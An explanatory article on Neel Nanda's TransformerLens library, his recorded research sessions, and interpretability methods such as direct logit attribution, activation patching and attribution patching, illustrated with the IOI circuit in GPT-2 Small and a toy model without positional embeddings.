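# Neel Nanda's TransformerLens demonstrations and research recordings

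## What the videos are and what Nanda wanted them to show

Neel Nanda is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. In 2022 he wrote TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and changing the activations of language models, and he published notebooks that demonstrate it. From November 2022 he also released research recordings, which show him working on a question in real time, with mistakes and debugging left in. They run from 45 minutes to three hours and deal with small questions. Nanda released them mainly to show how the work goes.

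### Nanda and his field

Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 2020 and interned at two trading firms before deciding against finance. According to his *About Me* page, he then spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI before joining the AI company Anthropic, where he worked under Chris Olah, a founder of the field. There he helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper on how to break a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) into parts that people can analyse. He then left to work independently, and was still doing so when he recorded an interview for the podcast AXRP (2023). The first research recording dates from this period.

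Nanda later joined Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had expected to work there as an individual researcher, but the head of the interpretability team stepped down a few months after he arrived and he took over. MATS, a research mentoring programme in which he supervises newcomers, lists him as a Staff Research Scientist and leader of that team.

Training a neural network adjusts a huge collection of numbers, the weights, until the network's outputs are good. Nobody writes down the procedure the weights carry out, and nobody can work it out just by looking at them, which is the problem the field tries to solve. Nanda's working assumption is that training produces an algorithm a person could understand, and that careful study can recover it. He called this a "bold hypothesis" in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a September 2023 interview with The Inside View.

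His favourite example is a small transformer that he studied after leaving Anthropic. Its task was modular addition, which wraps around as hours do on a clock. He found that the network represents each number as a rotation around a circle. Composing two rotations adds their angles, and because a full turn returns to the start, the sum wraps around automatically. He had not expected the network to use trigonometry. In the same interview he warned that researchers in this field fool themselves very easily, so an appealing explanation of a network needs tests that could disprove it.

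Nanda's view of what the field should attempt has since shifted. In December 2025 he, Lewis Smith and six colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems directly relevant to AI safety. The recordings belong to the earlier programme, which aimed to take a model apart and say what each piece does.

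### What happens inside a language model

Nanda's main demonstration notebook analyses how GPT-2 Small, an openly available language model from OpenAI, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the unfinished sentence "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", a model that does this task well predicts "Mary" as the next word.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this sentence, each word is a token, and so is the comma. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and adds a positional embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

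The residual stream then passes through a series of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small. Each layer computes something from the stream's current value and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the vector at the final "to" is therefore the sum of the token's own vector, its positional embedding and the output of every component in every layer. Much of mechanistic interpretability relies on this, because a researcher can split the sum into its terms and ask how much each one contributed to the prediction.

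Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, while a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. Every head computes three vectors for each token. Nanda told The Inside View, roughly, that the key describes what information a token has to offer, the query describes what information a position needs, and the value is the information that moves. At the final "to", a head compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far. It gives closer matches larger weights, then adds the weighted mixture of values to the residual stream. If most of the weight falls on "Mary", the head carries information about "Mary" to the position where the model makes its prediction.

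The comparison treats each key separately, so it gives the head no information about the order of the earlier tokens, such as that the sixteenth comes right before the seventeenth. This is why transformers normally need positional embeddings, and why Nanda could build his first recording around a model that had none.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities. So if the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by *d*, the model gives "Mary" *e*^*d* times the probability of "John". A difference of 3 means a factor of about 20, and a difference of 0 means no preference. Nanda uses this logit difference as his main measure of how well the model does the task.

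All the intermediate quantities here (keys, queries, attention weights, the state of the residual stream after the fifth layer) are activations. They change with every input, while the model's learned weights stay the same.

### TransformerLens

Ordinary software for running language models returns the final output and makes the activations awkward to access. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda found excellent free tools for using and training models but almost none for looking inside them. He explains in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that this frustrated him enough to write his own. He took the core features from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, and credits Olah and Nelson Elhage, who built it.

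TransformerLens loads an open model by name. Its `run_with_cache` command runs the model on a text and stores every activation. When Nanda runs GPT-2 Small on a 33-token passage and looks up the first layer's attention weights, he gets twelve 33-by-33 grids, one for each head, containing the weight that every token gives to every other. Storing every activation can fill the computer's memory for bigger models or longer texts, so the user can also request only a few named activations and stop the run early.

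The third function is intervention. TransformerLens places a "hook point" around each activation, where the user can attach a short function called a hook. When the run reaches that point, the hook receives the value the model has just computed and can return a different one, which the rest of the computation then uses. In the demo notebook, Nanda uses a hook to set the values of one first-layer head to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453. This means the (geometric) average probability it gives the correct next token falls to less than a quarter of what it was. One run on one passage shows only that the head matters there, and finding out what it does takes further experiments. Activation patching also uses hooks, with the replacement value taken from a run on another prompt.

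Hooks also cause a common bug. A hook stays attached to the model until something removes it. The usual command removes the hook after the run, but if the hook contains an error and the run crashes, the hook can stay attached and silently distort later experiments.

Nanda designed the library for exploratory analysis, which means running many quick experiments to form hypotheses before testing any of them rigorously. He wanted the wait between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result to be as short as possible, so that research would "feel like play". In the notebook, he refers readers who want to judge how well the library does this to his IOI analysis and his "recording of myself doing research". The library's *Tutorials* page also points to both. The first recording was partly a software demonstration from the start. Nanda wrote that the experiment was a good excuse to test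 the library, which he still called EasyTransformer at the time.

The software has changed a lot since then, and other people now maintain it. Larson (2026), who became primary maintainer in February 2026, announced the current major version in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April. Earlier versions had a single transformer implementation, HookedTransformer, and developers had to translate every new type of model into it. This delayed support for new models, and any mismatch with the original could cause errors. The new interface, TransformerBridge, uses an adapter to attach hook points to the unmodified model code from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. At release it covered 48 architectures and some 9,000 models, compared with the little over 40 models mentioned in Nanda's demo notebook.

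Someone who follows an old notebook today will find most of it familiar. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work exactly as before, and a compatibility layer keeps old code running. The main trap is that HookedTransformer simplified the weights on loading, while the new interface, TransformerBridge, does so only if the user asks. The simplification makes the internals easier to analyse without changing the predictions, so someone who loads GPT-2 without it may see internal numbers that differ from Nanda's. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, though he has not made that decision official.

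### The recordings

Nanda's published research recordings cover three topics. He investigates whether a transformer without positional embeddings can derive token positions by itself (a two-layer model can) and how a one-layer toy model keeps track of opening and closing brackets. He also studies mover heads, which are attention heads that carry a word from earlier in the text to the place where the model predicts it. A repost site's page for the *real-time research walkthrough* on mover heads lists the running times of all five videos, and a copy of that page from August 2024 dates the mover-heads video to about a year earlier.

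| Recording | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Can a transformer re-derive positional information? | 1 November 2022 | 1 h 38 min |
| Mover heads, part 1 | about 2023 | 2 h |
| Mover heads, part 2 | about 2023 | 2 h 59 min |
| Parenthesis balancing in a one-layer toy model, part 1 | listed under 22 August 2023 | 1 h 46 min |
| Parenthesis balancing in a one-layer toy model, part 2 | listed under 22 August 2023 | 46 min |

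The videos last a little over nine hours in total. Nanda told The Inside View that there were seven hours, which fits the positional and mover-heads videos alone (6 h 37 min), so he was probably speaking before the parenthesis videos came out. He also said he had another sixteen hours of unreleased material, some of which may be the parenthesis sessions. It is unclear whether he ever published the rest.

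Nanda's website describes the videos as "live walkthroughs of research". He told his interviewer that a good way to make himself work was to announce that he would spend several hours doing research on a Zoom call, record it, and invite people to watch. So some sessions had a live audience, and the public got the recordings afterwards.

### How the format began

The research recordings grew out of videos about papers. Nanda credits the idea to Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had filmed himself reading an interactive article and playing with its graphics. The video was in the style of a "Let's Play", in which someone plays a video game and talks over it. Cammarata said that people liked the video and that it took trivial effort compared with writing the paper.

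One evening in Constellation, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, Nanda decided to do the same for *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which he thought was very good and widely misunderstood. He sat in a call booth, recorded with his laptop's built-in microphone, drew diagrams on the trackpad and talked for about three hours, until three in the morning. He published the recording on 14 October 2022. It got around 5,000 views and a retweet from Dominic Cummings, the former British government adviser. Several people told Nanda that the paper had made no sense to them until they heard him go through it.

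Eighteen days later he published the first research recording, which kept the low-budget production and running commentary. Nanda had co-written the paper he discussed in the earlier walkthrough, so he already knew its results. In the new video he had to train a model, decide what to measure and interpret the plots as they appeared on his screen.

### "Warts and all"

In the post that accompanied the video, *Real-Time Research Recording* (2022), Nanda called it an experiment in publishing "warts and all" research. He hoped to give viewers a flavour of how long each step takes, how often something goes wrong, what he keeps in his head as he works, what being confused looks like and how he tries to get out of it. He warned that the video included fifteen minutes of debugging sudden jumps in the training loss. A finished paper would probably not mention this fault, but debugging it takes up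 about 15 per cent of the video.

Few people could have learned these things by sitting next to a practitioner. Nanda had worked under Olah's supervision at Anthropic, but even in 2023 he estimated that the whole field had only 30 to 50 people. When The Inside View asked how he studies a model's weights, he began by telling viewers to watch the recordings. He then described three ways he works. Sometimes he has a guess and runs experiments to confirm it. Sometimes he worries that a result looks too good and tries to disprove it. And sometimes he is confused and plots whatever he is curious about until he has something to work with. He thought this last habit had led to his biggest insights. It is also hard to convey in a paper, which usually presents experiments in the order that makes the argument clearest.

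Nanda cautioned that the first recording covers a small, self-contained question, which he picked because it would make a good example to film. He also said he would not have published the video had it been "TOO much of a mess". The recording is therefore a fair sample of the small failures within a session that worked out, such as a bad training run or a puzzling plot, but a poor guide to how often whole projects fail. The sixteen unreleased hours are not necessarily failed sessions, though, since he described them as something he "should really get around to putting out".

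## Finding a circuit in GPT-2 Small: the exploratory and patching demonstrations

Nanda's most detailed written demonstration of how he explores a model is a notebook, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. In it he searches GPT-2 Small for the IOI circuit, the set of components that together carry out the task. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a paper by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads of seven kinds. Nanda knew these results and wanted to show how much of the circuit a few quick, general techniques could recover. He warns readers that he will "skimp on rigour" to do so.

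Two more notebooks cover activation patching and attribution patching, and Nanda also explained attribution patching in a long post. TransformerLens' list of tutorials mentions no video for any of the three notebooks. In a related two-part video, which Nanda introduced in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, he and three of the Redwood authors discuss their paper. He links the exploratory notebook separately, as a model of what early exploration of such a task might look like. He also meant people to reuse its code, and in his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a weekend hackathon, he tells beginners to copy from it heavily.

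### Setting up the question

Nanda first checks that the model can do the task. His test prompt says that John and Mary went to the store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small gives " Mary" a probability of 70.07 per cent. The next most likely tokens are " the" at 4.67 per cent and " John" at 4.54 per cent.

He then writes eight prompts from four sentence templates, using each template twice so that each of its two names is the right answer once. Every name is a single token and every prompt has 15 tokens, so a given position plays the same role in every prompt. The logit difference averages 3.552, which Nanda rounds to 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. It ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across the prompts.

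Pairing the prompts so that each name is correct once cancels GPT-2 Small's bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", which is present whatever the sentence says. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the model's recognition that a name should come next, so these prompts cannot reveal how the model recognises that.

Before running experiments, Nanda spends some time guessing how a transformer might do the task. He warns against both confusion, where a researcher has no hypotheses and flounders in data, and dogmatism, where the researcher clings to a wrong hypothesis or avoids the experiments that might refute it. He admits to "cheating somewhat", since he already knows the answer.

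Nanda starts from the observation that attention is bad at counting. A head that gives a weight of 0.3 to each of two copies of "John" produces the same output as one that gives 0.6 to a single copy. So the last token, "to", is a poor place to work out which name occurs twice. The second "John" is a better place, because a head there only has to look for an earlier copy of the same token. Other heads would then have to carry the result to the last token. Nanda sees two ways the model might use it. The model might gather both names and have an MLP delete the repeated one, in which case MLPs should write most of the answer into the logits. Or a head might avoid attending to the repeated name and copy the other, in which case most of the answer should come from attention heads.

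### Working back from the answer

To find out which components write the answer, Nanda uses direct logit attribution. The final residual stream at "to" is a sum, so he can measure each term separately. Let *c* be the vector that one component added, and let *d* be the model's output vector for "Mary" minus its output vector for "John". Before reading the stream, the model applies LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, here by dividing it by some number *s*. The component's contribution to the logit difference is then

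(*c* · *d*) / *s*.

The method treats *s* as a constant, although *s* depends on the whole stream. As a check, Nanda applies the formula to the complete stream and gets back 3.552.

Up to layer 7, the accumulated stream shows no ability to do the task. Almost all the improvement comes from the attention heads of layer 9, and the later layers make performance slightly worse. MLPs contribute little, which supports the copying explanation. Within the attention layers, a few of the 144 heads have most of the effect. L9H6 and L9H9 push strongly towards the right name, while L10H7 and L11H10 push against it. Nanda counts from zero, so L9H9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. L10H7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely, which Nanda could not explain.

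The attention patterns show that the helpful and harmful heads all attend from "to" to the indirect object, "Mary". Heads like L9H9 are name movers, which copy the attended name into the prediction. L10H7 and L11H10 are negative name movers, which suppress the name they attend to. Nanda cautions that a head attending to "Mary" collects whatever the residual stream holds at that position, which may not be information about the word itself.

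This does not explain how a name mover finds the right name. Direct logit attribution cannot show how, because it detects only components that write directly to the output.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching can detect components earlier in the circuit. With the John and Mary prompts, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and store all the activations.
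2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value, for example the residual stream at "to" at the start of layer 8. The rest of the run continues from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", has moved towards its clean value.

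Across the eight prompts, the average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean runs and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. Nanda rescales the patched result *p* to (*p* + 3.55) / 7.10, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. He repeats the experiment for every combination of the 12 layers and 15 positions, 180 patches in total.

In the early layers, only the repeated name after the comma matters, and patching that position restores nearly the whole clean result. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final "to", and from then on only that position matters.

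The setup determines where the difference between the runs starts and ends. The prompts differ only in the name after the comma, so at first the difference is all at that token. The model's prediction comes from the last token, so by the end the difference must all be there. Nanda learned that the information moves directly from one token to the other, skipping the tokens in between, and that it does so within about two layers.

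Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that the result does not show what the model computes along the way. The result would be the same whether the model detects at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and passes that fact on, or passes on the name "John" itself and does the comparison at the last token.

A successful patch also shows only that an activation is sufficient to restore the answer in this context. If either of two heads can supply the name alone, patching in either one works, even though the model could produce the answer without it. If the model needs both heads together, patching in just one has no effect. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether an activation is necessary. In that test, corrupting one head has no effect if the other can supply the name alone, but it breaks the answer if the model needs both. The score can also be misleading,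 because a patch that only removes the model's preference brings the logit difference to zero and scores 0.5, although it has restored nothing.

### The circuit Nanda recovered

Nanda next patches smaller pieces of the model. When he patches whole attention and MLP layers, only the attention layers and the first MLP matter much. He suspects GPT-2 Small uses the first MLP as an extension of its token vectors on every task.

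Then he patches each head's output. After that, he separately patches its attention pattern (which positions it attends to) and its values (the information it moves from those positions). Ten heads stand out, and they fall into three groups.

| Heads | Where they look | Patch that matters | Role in the Redwood paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | From the repeated name to its first copy (L3H0) or to the token after it (L5H5, L6H9) | Attention pattern | Detect the repetition |
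| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | From "to" to the repeated name | Values | Carry the result to "to", which steers name movers away from the repeated name |
| L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | From "to" to the indirect object | Attention pattern | Copy the name (L9H9) or suppress it (L10H7, L11H10) |

The design of the prompts explains the third column. Everything before the repeated name is identical in both prompts, so the values there are too. The early and late heads attend to those positions, so a patch can change only their attention patterns. The middle heads attend to the repeated name in both runs, but the values there differ.

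With L9H6 from the earlier analysis, Nanda had eleven of the 26 heads and a fair account of how they fit together. He missed some of the others because comparing two prompts doesn't reveal heads that behave the same way on both, such as the circuit's previous-token heads.

Surprisingly, L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads, which continue repeated text. They find an earlier copy of the current token, attend to the token after it and predict that that token will come next. Nanda confirms this by running the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Induction seems excessive for a task that only requires spotting a repeated name. He guesses that training had already produced these heads for their usual job, and that the model reused them because they respond to repetition.

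The other anomaly is harder to deal with. L9H9 directly contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, so zeroing its output at "to" should cut the total from 3.55 to about 0.57. The printed output shows that it falls only to 2.92 (the commentary mistakenly gives 2.99). Later heads compensate because L10H7 suppresses the right name less, which adds about 1, and L10H10, a backup name mover, adds about 0.8. Nanda rules out a change in the LayerNorm scale as the explanation, since it averages only 4 per cent, and leaves the rest as an exercise. L9H9 would therefore seem to hardly matter if a researcher judged it only by removing it.

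### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation. This is manageable for 144 heads in a small model, but too slow for single neurons or large models. Nanda worked on a faster way to estimate the results at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after Olah suggested looking at gradients.

Take the corrupted run and treat the logit difference as a function *f* of a single activation *a*, with everything else in the input held fixed. Activation patching measures the change exactly:

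*f*(*a*_clean) − *f*(*a*_corrupted).

The gradient of *f* at the corrupted value gives the slope there, meaning how much the logit difference changes for a very small change in each element of *a*. If *f* were a straight line, the slope times the distance would give the exact change. Attribution patching assumes that it is close to one:

effect ≈ sum over elements of (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) × gradient on the corrupted run.

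If one element is 2 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, and the slope is 0.1, it contributes 0.3 to the estimate. The method is fast because a single backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives the slope for every activation in the model. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations.

Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. At the usual 64 dimensions per head, the model has 25 heads per layer and 1,200 in all. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold reduction. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first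 patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 forward passes, and then patch position by position only the heads that mattered. But the number of components grows quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

In the notebook that accompanies the post, Nanda compares the two methods on the IOI circuit. The estimates agree well with the exact results for head outputs and for queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They also work for most whole layers but are poor for the first MLP and the residual stream.

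The gradient gives a linear estimate of a patch's effect, which is most accurate for small changes. One head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so patching it changes the stream only slightly. Patching the whole stream at a position replaces all the information there. Nanda blamed LayerNorm for much of the resulting error. LayerNorm rescales its input to a fixed size, so changing the stream's length but not its direction doesn't affect the next layer's input. The gradient therefore ignores the part of a patch that points along the existing stream. That part is usually negligible for a small patch, but may not be for a whole-stream patch. The method failed even in the last layers, where he had expected near-perfect estimates.

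A later experiment counts against this explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Small retrained to work without LayerNorm, and attribution patching of its residual stream was no more accurate than in the ordinary model. The error probably comes from other non-linear steps, though the advice to avoid large patches still holds.

### Components the estimate misses

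Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to find candidates, which a researcher would then check with exact patches. Underestimating a head's importance is therefore worse than overestimating it, because the researcher would catch an overestimate during the check but would never check a head whose score is near zero.

Kramár and colleagues, with Nanda as a co-author, looked for such misses in models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes. One is saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight on it follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises, and the curve is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a patch raises the score from −6 to 6. The weight goes from 0.002 to 0.998, but a straight-line estimate from the starting slope gives a rise of only 0.03. To correct this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the straight-line estimate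 only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total to 0.1, low enough to overlook. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. This helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

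The improved method, AtP*, found the important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and plain attribution patching also beat the other approximations. AtP* can still miss important components, so they added a check. After setting aside the top-ranked components, the researcher patches random groups of the rest and calculates, at a chosen confidence level, how large an effect a missed component could have. Unlike Nanda in his post, they copy corrupted activations into the clean run and take the gradient there, so their scores indicate which components are necessary.

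*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the errors by comparing estimates with exact patches for the five most influential components on each task. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 18 per cent of the range of true effects, and the ranking recovered 95 per cent of the 20 most important heads. One notable error was L4H11, which ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Alexandre Variengien, one of the Redwood authors, calls it a sharp previous-token head in a list of open problems that Nanda published with the walkthrough video.) The circuit Nanda chose for his demonstration therefore suits the method fairly well. On factual recall the error was higher, at 52 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 69 per cent in Pythia-410M.

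Zhang and Wang also tried adding a term for the curvature of *f*, computed in five small steps. This correction cut the IOI error in GPT-2 Small to 3 per cent but left the factual-recall errors at 41 and 64 per cent. By their count, it takes ten backward passes per head. An exact patch takes one forward pass, so it seems more efficient for checking individual heads.

Attribution patching's errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to all the estimates they did not check. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same computing time for exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons. The gain was larger for average effects over many factual prompts, where corrections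 learned from earlier prompts removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error.

Attribution patching can agree closely with exact patching in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated with the exact results at 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional changes would have the largest positive effect of any type tested, but exact patching showed a negative effect.

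## The 2022 recording: can a transformer work out token positions by itself?

For his first research recording, Nanda used a toy model, a very small network trained so that researchers can study its workings closely. He removed the positional embeddings and trained the model to predict the previous token at each position. In the sequence "red green blue", the right answer at "blue" is "green".

With positional embeddings, a single attention head can do this easily. At position 7, for example, its query needs to match the key at position 6. Without positional embeddings, the first layer's keys depend only on the token at each position, so a query can't select a key by its position. Nanda found that a two-layer model can still learn the task by computing the positions itself.

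### Why one layer fails

Attention alone ignores the order of earlier tokens, so a single layer gives the same output at "blue" for "red green blue" and "green red blue", although the right answer changes from "green" to "red".

A single layer can still rule out the current token. In *Sparse attention 2* (January 2026), Liu trained one attention layer without positional embeddings on this task. In the two-token version, the token vectors settled on a circle, and the layer scored each pair of tokens by roughly minus their inner product. Each token therefore scored lowest with itself, so the head attended to the other one, which solves the task when there are only two. In longer sequences, the head excludes the current token but chooses at random among the rest, so it is right a third of the time with four tokens and about 1 per cent of the time with a hundred.

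### How the causal mask gives away position

In a language model of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using the token it has to predict. It also means the first token averages over one token, the second over two, and so on.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains why this makes a second layer so useful. In the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), the first layer attends to the same three tokens from the third position. From the first position, it attends only to *a* in one sequence and only to *b* in the other, so its output vectors there differ. The second layer attends to those vectors from the third position, so its input differs between the two orders.

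A commenter under Nanda's post, dkirmani, guessed that the experiment would fail without the mask. Nanda agreed, because the model would then be "purely symmetric". Haviv, Ram and colleagues had tested this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), using a larger model that fills in missing words and can look in both directions. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 4.06 with learned positional embeddings and 147.18 without any.

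Irie's example shows that information about order reaches the second layer. It doesn't say how a model could turn that information into a position and use it. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that this is possible by choosing suitable weights by hand:

1. A head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly, so at position *n* every token gets a weight of 1/*n*. The head's value is 1 for a special token that marks the start of the text and 0 for every other token. Its output is therefore 1/*n*, which is 1 at the first position, 0.5 at the second and 0.33 at the third.
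2. The first layer's MLP converts 1/*n* into *n* and writes it to the residual stream.
3. In the second layer, the query at position *n* contains the pair (1, −*n*), and the key at position *i* contains (*i*, 1). Their dot product is *i* − *n*, so the score falls by 1 for every step back.

This favours the current token, whereas Nanda's task needs the one before it. A small change fixes that. Suppose the MLP also writes the square of the position, the query is (2(*n* − 1), −1) and the key is (*i*, *i*²). The score is then

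2(*n* − 1)*i* − *i*² = (*n* − 1)² − (*i* − (*n* − 1))².

At position 7, the scores for positions 5, 6 and 7 are 35, 36 and 35, and earlier positions score lower still. If the weights are five times larger, the head puts almost 99 per cent of its attention on position 6.

The example depends on the start token being different from the others. If every value is the same, evenly weighted attention produces the same average at every position, so the average carries no information about position. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a sequence consists of one token repeated, a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output at every position, however many layers it has.

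The signal also gets harder to read as the text gets longer. Its values at positions 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, but its values at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth.

This illustrates what a two-layer model could do. Nanda first had to get his model to train properly, then look inside it to find out what it had actually learned.

### Fifteen minutes of loss spikes

A viewer with the username MadHatter later traced the sudden jumps in Nanda's training loss to the learning-rate schedule.

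The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers often start with a low rate and raise it over the first steps, because large early updates can make training unstable. Nanda's schedule multiplied the base rate by a factor that depended on the step number. According to MadHatter, the code took the maximum of 1 and step/100 when it should have taken the minimum.

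| Training step | With min(1, step/100) | With max(1, step/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

With the maximum, there is no gradual start, and the rate keeps rising after step 100. MadHatter pointed out that this fits the video, where training went well for a while and then became unstable. The bug was easy to miss because at step 200 the rate is still only twice what it should be. MadHatter then changed "max" to "min" in Nanda's notebook, ran it again and got a much smoother loss curve.

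### How far the analysis got

The two-layer model learned the task despite the faulty schedule. Nanda then looked at how it did so, but didn't finish. The accompanying notebook, No Position Experiment, is described in TransformerLens as one that "makes a start" at the analysis.

Another of MadHatter's comments gives the best published account of where the video leaves off. By the end, the first layer's MLP was producing what looked like fairly clean positional embeddings, which is where they would appear in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues. In the second layer, tokens also attended to themselves, which is odd for a model that needs the previous token. MadHatter suggested that this might help erase the current token. That is plausible, because the residual stream carries the current token's vector to the output, where it could push the model towards the wrong answer.

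These are one viewer's impressions of some plots, and activation patching could test them. For example, a researcher could overwrite the first MLP's output at position 10 with its output at position 9. If the second layer gets position information from that output, a head that attended from position 10 to position 9 should now attend to position 8.

In his post, Nanda asked whether he should make a second half, and at least two viewers said they wanted to see how the research turned out. He appears never to have published one.

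*Sparse attention 7*, a later experiment by Liu, is the closest thing to a follow-up. Liu trained small models to output the token at one fixed position in a sequence of ten random tokens, repeating the training for each position. A single attention layer could retrieve only the last token, which is the current one. With two layers, the model could also retrieve tokens near the start, but those in the middle remained difficult. Using three layers or a different vector size made no real difference. These models had only attention layers. When Liu added MLPs and residual connections, the long stretch of difficult middle positions broke up into an irregular pattern, so the attention-only results may not carry over to a full transformer like Nanda's.

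### What other researchers already knew

Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Redwood paper on IOI, left a comment pointing to the March 2022 study by Haviv and colleagues. Nanda had not seen it when he made the recording, though someone had since mentioned it to him on Twitter. He thought the two projects complemented each other.

Haviv and colleagues worked with ordinary language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. On a large collection of English text, their biggest model had a perplexity of 13.10 without positional encodings and 13.05 with learned ones. The best method they tried was ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. It reached 12.51, so leaving out the encodings did make the model perform worse.

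To test whether the model had worked out token positions, they trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict a token's position from its vector. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could estimate the position, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on a model with learned position embeddings. It was more accurate near the start of the text, as one would expect if the signal behaves like 1/*n*.

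A probe can detect information the model never uses, so they also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The model's average loss on the chosen token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relies on word order, but not how it works out that order. They conjectured that the model estimates how many tokens come before each position. A two-layer toy model is a much better place to test this idea than a 24-layer language model, so Nanda's unfinished analysis would have been worth completing.

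Irie and his colleagues had already reported in 2019 that transformer language models work well without positional encodings, and had trained some with up to 112 layers. Irie thinks later researchers kept rediscovering this partly because nobody had published a clear explanation. In the 2019 models, the first layer attended mainly to the current token and the second spread its attention evenly over the text so far. Models can therefore learn the even attention that the 1/*n* example needs, though in these models it appeared one layer later than in the example.

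A transformer can also get position information without a special start token. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings (2025)* points out that vectors at nearby positions tend to be more alike. If a head averages evenly over everything so far, its outputs at positions 9 and 10 have nine tokens in common. For unrelated token vectors of similar size, the outputs at position *m* and a later position *n* have a cosine similarity of about √(*m*/*n*), which is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10 and 0.71 for positions 5 and 10. A later head that attends more to similar vectors would then attend more to recent tokens, because the mask hides later ones.

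### Models without positional encodings since then

Interest in models without explicit position encodings has grown because these encodings often work badly on texts longer than those in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. For most tasks, they trained on problems up to length 20 and tested on problems up to length 40. Models without encodings matched or beat the best explicit method on the longer problems.

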